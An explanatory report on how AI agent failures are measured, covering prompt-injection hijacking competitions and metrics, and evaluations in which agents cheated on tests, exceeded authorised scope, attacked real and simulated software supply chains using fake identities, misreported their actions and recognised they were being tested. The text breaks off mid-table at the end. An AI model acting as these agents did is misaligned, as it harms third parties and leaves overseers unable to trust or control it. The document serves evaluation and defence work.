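In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The table shows the results in three ways for the most resistant model, the least resistant model and all 13 together.

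| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Models with at least one success | Hijacked | Hijacked | 13 of 13 (100%) |

Gemini was 17 times as easy to hijack as Opus when measured by attempts, but less than three times as easy when measured by scenarios, and the last row shows no difference between them. A fourth measure is the success rate among submitted attacks, since participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and the overall success rate among these was 12.8 percent.

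The attack success rate per attempt falls if participants keep trying hopeless attacks. More attempts cannot lower the success rate per scenario, since one successful attack is enough for a scenario to count as a success. A company deciding which jobs to give an agent would probably learn more from the rate per scenario, but it would also need to know how hard participants had tried.

### The 2025 hijacking study

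The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later that year, published an earlier study of hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025. It describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions for a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

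The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The institute's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

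The model had not changed, so the rise from 11 to 81 percent reflects better attacks. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent resisted almost nine in ten attacks. The model is now several generations old, and neither figure measures how well current agents resist attack, but a low attack success rate can still mean that testers have not tried strong enough attacks.

The institute also looked separately at five tasks an attacker might set, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but getting the agent to run a malicious program usually worked, while stealing files seldom did. A developer could lower the average by making the agent refuse only the harmless email, which would do little for the user's security.

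### Trying the same attack again

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send more. Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 25, this is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 0.72. An attack that fails 19 times in 20 would have a 72 percent chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

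The institute tested the effect of repetition by trying each of its five tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. With p = 0.57, the formula predicts a rate of almost 100 percent, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion.

The prediction fails because 57 percent is an average across tasks that differ in difficulty, and repeating an attack helps only on tasks where it can succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 71.25 percent of attempts at each of four tasks and never at a fifth, for an average of 57 percent. After 25 attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at the first four and still failed at the fifth, so the average rises to about 80 percent. The institute's actual rates were different.

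If the attempts at each task are independent, applying the formula to the average rate across tasks with different rates overestimates the result, because the curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. Over 25 attempts, raising the rate per attempt from 0 to 20 percent raises the result from 0 to over 99 percent, while raising it from 60 to 80 percent barely changes it. An evaluator should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

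The competition's figures show a similar gap. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. The comparison is rough because participants didn't divide their attempts evenly or simply repeat one attack, but it shows that calculating an agent's long-run risk from its average score would be misleading.

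Testing an attack once is also unreliable. Gray Swan could test each attack only once per model during the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to block those attacks and attackers find new ones. Testers who adapt their attacks to each model imitate a determined attacker more closely, but their results are harder to compare because each model has faced a different test.

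Dziemian and colleagues tried both approaches on largely the same models. After the competition, they collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model that could process them. The success rate rose from 0.5 to 2.5 percent against Opus 4.5 and from 8.5 to 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher rates were to be expected because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The ranking also changed. Gemini had been the easiest model to hijack in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53 percent) and Nova 1 Premier (51 percent) were hijacked more often on the fixed set.

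A model's score also depends on which models the attacks had originally worked on. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 344 for Gemini. A set collected mainly from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it would if skilled people attacked it directly.

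CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents competitions as a way to keep tests up to date, but they have weaknesses. In this one, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, and Anthropic's models came out best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and varied their order, so participants are unlikely to have favoured any company, but the choice of scenarios could still have affected the results.

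Gray Swan has continued to hold the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round, so if attackers succeed less often from one round to the next, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder.

Tests of newer models have not settled how well they resist attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents that models process to produce compliance records. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7 percent of cases on average, compared with 55.8 percent for the much older GPT-4o and more than 80 percent for three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5's results varied widely by category of attack, and four categories succeeded 5 percent of the time or less. In Gray Swan's competition, the rate for an earlier model in the same series, Sonnet 4.5,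 was 1.0 percent. The two Sonnet figures don't show that the newer model is ten times easier to hijack, because the first test used a fixed range of attacks on document processing, while the competition counted every attempt by hundreds of people against agents with tools.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) automates the search for attacks. It calculates its rates per scenario instead of per attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with the competition's main figures either.

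### What counts as a successful attack

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final response concealed what had happened. Under these rules, an attack that made the agent send the user's files to a stranger failed if the agent then told the user about it, but the same attack would have succeeded in the 2025 study.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the other conditions, so its published rate is 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions met them, so its rate would be roughly four times as high without those conditions. Concealment is worth measuring because a user who notices an attack can respond to it. But a company worried about leaks would want the rate that counts every harmful action, because an attacker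 who has obtained files keeps them even if the user notices.

Two tests can also use the same success condition but judge it differently. A program can check whether an agent called a particular tool, but a person or another AI model has to interpret the response to judge concealment. In the competition, an AI judge scored each condition from 0 to 10, and an attack needed more than 7. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, reports that 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded according to an AI judge and 15.4 percent according to a rule-based check.

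Baek and colleagues point out that researchers use "attack success rate" for everything from producing forbidden text to changing an outside system. They recommend separating three levels:

- **Model compromise:** the attack changes the model's response.
- **Agent compromise:** the attack changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action.
- **System impact:** the attack causes a harmful or unauthorised change that someone can verify.

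Suppose hidden text causes the email agent to try to send the week's calendar to a stranger, but a network rule blocks the message. The attack has compromised the model and the agent but had no impact on the system. A test that stopped when the agent called the mail tool would count the attack as successful, but a test that checked the stranger's inbox would not.

### From a model's score to a deployed agent

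The harm from a hijacked agent depends largely on its harness and environment, so a model's score is a poor measure of the risk to a particular company. If 5 percent of attacks succeed against a model, that figure is the same whether a company runs the model in a closed sandbox or gives it the password to the payroll system. Anthropic therefore suggests that companies ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, not only whether an attacker could compromise it.

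Anthropic also complains that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, against synthetic attacks and in unrealistic environments. Companies rarely run realistic tests because each one requires custom engineering. Anthropic sells products with additional defences around its models and would benefit if buyers gave it credit for them, but the complaint is fair. It applies to the competition too, even though Anthropic's own models did well there. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that some normally put around their models, and it disabled extended reasoning for most of the models. A finished product might therefore resist attacks better than its model did in the competition.

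Other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would normally be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That description is too strong for a rate per attempt, because participants varied in skill and a specialist team might succeed much more often. Real attackers may also be able to adapt over several turns, which the competition didn't allow.

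A newer Gray Swan contest should come closer to real conditions, because it offers prizes for indirect prompt injections against the harnesses of finished products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, although the model's developer, Reflection, is one of the sponsors. Even a test of a production harness wouldn't determine the consequences of an attack for a particular customer, whose settings control which accounts and files the agent can reach.

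### What defences cost

A low attack success rate is only good if the agent can still do its job. An agent that never opens email can't be hijacked through it, but it also can't use email to confirm a meeting. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting usefulness alongside security, together with the extra computing, delay and human attention that a defence requires. They also want evaluators to state whether the attackers adapted to the defence. Only seven of the 22 studies they examined tested a defence.

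A defence can also change how many attacks an agent encounters. If testers hide an attack in a file that an undefended agent opens halfway through a task, the defended agent may never open that file. *MetaPI* (2026), which converts ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection, therefore reports two attack success rates. The net rate divides successful attacks by all the original attacks, while the effective rate divides them by only the attacks that the agent reached.

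For example, suppose testers plant 100 attacks, the defended agent never reaches 60 of them, and ten of the other 40 succeed. The net rate is 10 percent and the effective rate is 25 percent. If the agent avoided the 60 attacks by finding a safer way to do the work, the net rate fairly credits the defence. If it gave up on the tasks early, the net rate makes the defence look better than it is. Testers can tell which happened only by measuring how many tasks the agent completed.

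### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has begun to publish guidance that could make such figures easier to interpret. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which is meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft covers automated benchmarks of language models, which are a different kind of test from a public competition in which people devise the attacks.

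Existing guides do not fully cover hijacking tests. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide to good practice that excludes adversarial testing and agent evaluations, and a hijacking test is both. For agents, the guide refers evaluators to AI 800-2, among other documents, for advice on reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. A published attack success rate would be easier to interpret if evaluators disclosed all three.

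In AI 800-3, a companion NIST report on the statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for using explicit statistical models to estimate a score's uncertainty, the sources of its variation and the difficulty of each test item. Difficulty estimates would help in interpreting the results of repeated attempts by showing when an average combines easy targets with nearly impossible ones.

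NIST illustrates the method with 22 models on three benchmarks of questions and tasks that don't involve an attacker. Hijacking adds another uncertainty, because an attacker may devise a better attack than those tested. A margin of error can't account for that, though it can describe what would happen if testers drew more attacks from the same pool. No ordinary margin around the 11 percent in the 2025 study would have extended to 81 percent.

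In August 2026, NIST also published a draft framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations, including for agents, instead of relying on generic tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four-stage method. A hospital that designed a test around its own records system would learn more about its risk than from a public benchmark, but its result would be harder to compare with those of other organisations.

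### Why a shared term is not enough

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. It would be a mistake to judge two medical treatments by comparing the two-year survival rate for one with the three-year rate for the other, even if both trials were large and careful. According to the paper, studies of attacks on AI often make this kind of comparison.

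Jailbreaking is the main example, but the conditions apply equally to hijacking. To make an attack success rate meaningful, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, how they combine individual attempts into one figure, which goals the attackers pursue, and what the attackers know and can do. The definition of hijacking doesn't settle these choices, so two evaluators can agree that an agent was hijacked whenever it carried out an attacker's task and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

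This weakens the suggestion that evaluators will be able to measure agent failures once NIST defines the terms. Definitions may be necessary for comparing results, but they are not sufficient for hijacking. Comparisons within a single test are much easier to defend because one evaluator can apply the same rules to every model, as Gray Swan did with 13 models without waiting for a national standard. To compare results between tests, evaluators would need to agree on the conditions or at least publish them in full. Anthropic says that agent security is improving but that there is "no agreed-upon way to measure by how much", and for hijacking the missing agreement is about how to run the test.

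## Measuring failures that no attacker provokes

A tester who plants a hijacking attack knows what the attacker wanted and can check whether the agent did it. When the email agent attaches the week's calendar to be helpful, there is no attacker's goal to check, so someone has to judge whether the user would have objected. The measured failure rate depends on that judgment.

### Deciding that an act was unwanted

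A tester can write a rule in advance and have a program apply it, for example by flagging every attachment the user didn't ask for. The program takes little compute and always gives the same answer for the same input. But it would flag an agenda that the user was glad to send, and it would miss the agent typing the week's appointments into its reply.

Broad rules are more useful for choosing which transcripts to examine. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity test transcripts for public web addresses and other signs of internet access, and the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reviewing each for one minute would take a person about 85 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

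Human reviewers can consider more context than a rule can, but they may still judge the same act differently. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to break into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code meant to exploit a known weakness in the simulated network. AISI counted the agent's use of the tunnel as unsanctioned. A reviewer who considered only the intended target might have called it permissible, while one who considered the outside service or the exposure of the test environment would probably have agreed with AISI.

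Model judges can read far more than people can, and AISI used one to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach a goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. The label doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent, so the judge doesn't have to establish what the agent was thinking. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

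AISI revised its judge several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the judge missed by checking it against examples that people had found. That check can't reveal kinds of cheating that people also overlook. AISI therefore treats its rates as lower bounds and reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results about what models can do.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a real failure, and a judge catches 90 percent of failures but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other runs. It will flag 9 real failures and about 100 harmless runs, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.1 percent, when the true rate is 0.1 percent.

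Asking the agent is even less reliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so a judge that read only the reasoning would miss actions that appear in the logs.

### Three scores for the same model

After evaluators identify cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

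METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

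The scoring rule affects the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving two honestly, cheating on five and failing three. The table shows its success rate under three rules, alongside METR's estimates for Sol.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
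| Not at all: discard the attempt | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's highest estimate is at least 23 times its lowest for the same model and the same recorded behaviour, because the estimates count cheating differently. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means, while counting it as failure measures what the model accomplishes within the rules. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly.

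Discarding the attempts is a fair compromise only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate may partly reflect the test. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

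### Ten runs and 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test in which Sol opened its server to the internet. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

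AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 runs. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

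Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, or 8.2 percent. The 19 actions average 0.16 per run, which could be misread as 16 percent of runs going wrong. The two figures differ because one run can contain several actions. Most of the actions here were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

The number of actions also depends on how reviewers divide up what an agent did. According to OpenAI, the other action attributed to Sol included reusing somebody's GitHub token, trying to get round request limits and registering accounts with outside providers. Another reviewer could reasonably count these as three actions, though the rate per run would stay the same.

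The rate per run has a different weakness because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The token that Sol reused had also come from another company's agent. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if AISI had prevented agents from using what others left behind, so an ordinary margin of error around 8.2 percent would be too narrow.

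AISI's configuration may have raised the rate further. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, but some agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for attacks. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. Those conditions help explain how the agents could attack real targets, but not why Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs and Sol in only one of 35.

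AISI discovered this because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody was watching the runs for unsanctioned behaviour as they happened. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, so the lack of reports from those tests isn't yet evidence that the agents behaved well.

### The supply-chain simulation

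AISI next studied the behaviour in a simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether models working on a hacking challenge would attack outside software that other people rely on. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the tools and the internet by writing the response to each of the agent's actions, so nothing the agent did could reach a real project.

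Some runs started from a compaction message, a summary that lets an agent continue a long task after it has run out of space for the full record. This put the agent in the middle of a task without AISI having to run the earlier part, and let AISI control what information the agent had. In other runs, AISI wrote the starting situation by hand instead.

Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

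Sol's figures of 2.9 percent in July and 6.3 percent in the simulation measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that it behaved worse in the simulation. The July figure covers any unsanctioned action during a whole run on the live internet. The simulation counted only completed supply-chain attacks, and it could place an agent well into a task, where an attack might be more likely.

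Astra's requests for permission create another problem for judges. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A judge that counted any reply as consent would excuse some of Astra's attacks but none of Sol's, even though telling Astra to use its best judgement doesn't give it authority over somebody else's software.

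AISI has since widened the test to 100 simulated scenarios, built for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Each includes a hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the challenge. Varying the scenarios makes it easier to tell a general tendency from a reaction to one unusual situation.

### What the disabled safeguards mean for deployment

Neither AISI test estimates how often a customer's agent will attack a software project, because both used hacking challenges with the classifiers off, while most customers use agents for other work with the classifiers on. If a classifier stopped 95 percent of the attacks in the simulation, a figure chosen only for illustration, Astra's rate would fall from 29.2 percent to about 1.5 percent. A fair estimate for deployment would require a test with the product's normal safeguards.

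The classifiers also block only certain kinds of behaviour. A filter designed to catch hacking would not normally stop an agent from attaching a calendar to an email.

Developers and evaluators do use models without these filters. OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards in the tests that led to real intrusions, so the higher rates matter to their own staff and to anyone their agents can reach. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks preventing harm may also require sandboxing and monitoring, which could become less reliable as models improve.

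### When testers see no failures

A test without any failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. The formula for repeated attacks applies here too: if p is the probability that a run fails, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 5 percent:

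(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 300 runs, p is just under 1 percent. So if a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, 300 clean tests can't rule out about 100 failures a day, though the real number could be much lower.

After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. Showing that an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day fails no more than once a day would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The Princeton researchers wanted 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability in critical infrastructure. Demonstrating 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and 99.999 percent takes about 300,000. If one run fails, demonstrating 99.9 percent takes about 4,700 runs.

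The same arithmetic applies to the five models with no unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. Their 44 clean runs together are compatible with a rate of up to 6.6 percent, more than twice the rate observed for Sol. The models averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 28 percent, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The test gives good reason to worry about Mythos 5 but little basis for calling any of these five models safe.

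An average failure rate also leaves out how consistent an agent is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 kinds of task and fails 1 percent of the time overall. It might always fail at one kind, and the company could then stop assigning it that work. Or it might fail unpredictably at all of them, so the company would have to supervise everything. Running each kind of task once can't distinguish these possibilities, so reliability tests have to repeat the same tasks.

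Repeating the same test can't replace running different ones, though. After three hundred clean runs of a meeting-booking test, testers still know almost nothing about what the agent will do when a calendar tool stops working. The 1 percent limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, and real users will eventually give the agent a task that no tester thought of.

### Agents that recognise a test

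More runs don't help if agents behave differently because they recognise that they're in a test. Suppose an agent recognises 80 percent of test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the others. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 5 percent, or 1 percent. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in real work will be 5 percent. More runs would only make the estimate of 1 percent more precise.

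An agent that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 continued an attack partly because it had concluded that its surroundings were staged. The evidence about what the agents believed in July is mixed, and AISI can't say when they understood that they were acting in the real world. Evaluators therefore can't simply raise or lower a measured failure rate to correct for an agent's belief that it is being tested.

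It is difficult to keep an agent from realizing that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the supply-chain simulation, AISI instructed the model playing the environment to notice when the tested agent had spotted a mistake, then go back and write a better response. This helps only when the agent writes down its suspicion, which it may not do.

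AISI said the main limitation of its Astra results was that the model recognised the simulation. This problem may be worse with OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models show much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A falling failure rate can therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and METR says that distinguishing the two requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

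### OpenAI's scope tests

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether agents stay within their authorised scope. It gives a model an impossible or corrupted task and measures whether the model exceeds its limits instead of stopping to ask for help. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, Sol exceeded its limits in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The institute notes that OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself.

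Astra did better than Sol when OpenAI tested whether the models would exceed their scope, but worse in AISI's simulation, which tested whether they would attack outside software. Safeguards were off in both tests, so they can't explain the difference. The scenarios may explain it, because a model can learn to stop when a task is impossible and still take an out-of-scope route when one seems likely to work. Astra may also have recognised one of the tests more often than the other.

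OpenAI also ran both models on simulated versions of its employees' coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks (about 6 per 10,000), compared with 73 flags for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags overall but more than Sol for searching for credentials, so a company mainly worried about stolen passwords would judge it less favourably.

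OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communicating its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the tests' design, the failure rates or the level it required, so outsiders can't compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, or judge how close it came to passing.

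Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and staying in scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. A scope test, like a test of defences against hijacking, should therefore also report how much of the permitted work the agent completed.

### Would better definitions have helped?

The third premise of Anthropic's argument is that nobody can count or compare harms without an agreed definition. METR, AISI and OpenAI all counted failures using their own definitions, so the premise holds at most for comparison. AISI's definition of cheating includes attempts that achieve nothing, while METR's wording refers to behaviour that improves the score. Two evaluators could report different rates for the same transcripts because of that difference alone.

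A shared scoring rule would have given METR one headline figure instead of three, but it would not have made that figure reliable. METR already had a standard rule, which produced an estimate of 11.3 hours, and it didn't trust the result because the model had cheated on tasks needed to measure its ability. Scoring those attempts differently would not show how the model would have done without cheating.

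AISI came close to testing the effect of a clearer definition when it rewrote the instructions in its simulation to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on an internet target, but these attacks were easier to classify because the new wording left little room to argue about whether they were authorised. The clearer wording couldn't show how often Astra would do the same outside a simulation. Estimating that requires realistic settings and, for models that rarely misbehave, many more runs.

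Definitions would probably help most with ordinary work. In a hacking challenge, the tester decides which machines are in scope, but few people set such clear limits on what an agent may do in their mailbox. OpenAI's flags on coding tasks come closest to measuring everyday failures, but OpenAI chose the threshold for a higher-severity flag, so another company could run 54,218 similar tasks and still be unable to compare its total with OpenAI's. If both companies recorded what each agent was permitted to do and what its user wanted, they could at least apply one threshold to both sets of records.

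## Counting incidents and grading their severity

Tests measure how often agents fail under conditions an evaluator chose. Measuring how often they fail outside those conditions requires counting real incidents, but the best-established catalogue in security lists vulnerabilities rather than incidents.

### Flaws and events

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident is something that happened. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each flaw it catalogues an identifier, so that everyone fixing it knows they mean the same one. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that researchers told Microsoft about the flaw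 and Microsoft fixed it. The paper mentions no victims, so EchoLeak may have been a vulnerability that never led to a harmful incident.

One compromised product can also cause many incidents. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach language models, contained a backdoor. It was on the public registry PyPI for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, because one company may download a package repeatedly or never run it.

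When an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform, there was no software bug to catalogue, because Terraform had worked as designed. The agent's poor judgement could count as a flaw in the model, but retraining a model is less precise than patching a program, and nobody could be sure that it had removed the mistake. Some failures without an attacker, however, are caused by ordinary bugs, such as a deletion tool that follows a Windows junction into another folder.

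Counts of published flaws are therefore a poor measure of harm. Help Net Security lists the agent projects with the most security advisories: the workflow platform n8n has 57, Claude Code 22 and AutoGPT 15. These totals rise when maintainers look harder for flaws and publish them. A deletion like the one at DataTalks.Club would not increase Claude Code's total.

### Thirty cases or more than 80

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. He puts the true number at "most likely over 80", based on his own tally of company reports and other documented cases. He says about half reached an outside party, but doesn't specify whether he means half of 30 or half of 80. His article names some of the victims but doesn't list the cases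 or explain what he counted as a case.

The developers' and evaluators' reports show how easily such totals diverge. The total is five if the UK AI Security Institute's July test and the Hugging Face intrusion count as one incident each and Anthropic's July cases are counted by affected organisation. The same events give a total of 26 if Anthropic's six runs and the institute's 19 unsanctioned actions are counted separately. The gap between 30 and 80 could therefore come from a different unit of counting, from cases the companies haven't disclosed, or from both. The figure of 80 is a vendor's estimate that the companies' reports don't confirm.

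Public databases have other biases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor find incidents mainly through news articles, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI. The AI Incident Database also has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit reports, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The AIAAIC Repository includes only events that have become public. If an agent deletes the wrong emails from a private mailbox, the incident probably won't appear in any of the three.

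A company's monitoring systems can miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also leave open how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments. If one faulty update made email agents at 400 companies share calendars, a database could reasonably record one incident or 400.

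### How long discovery takes

Many incidents enter the record months after they happen. The intervals below end at different points, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Event | Interval | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
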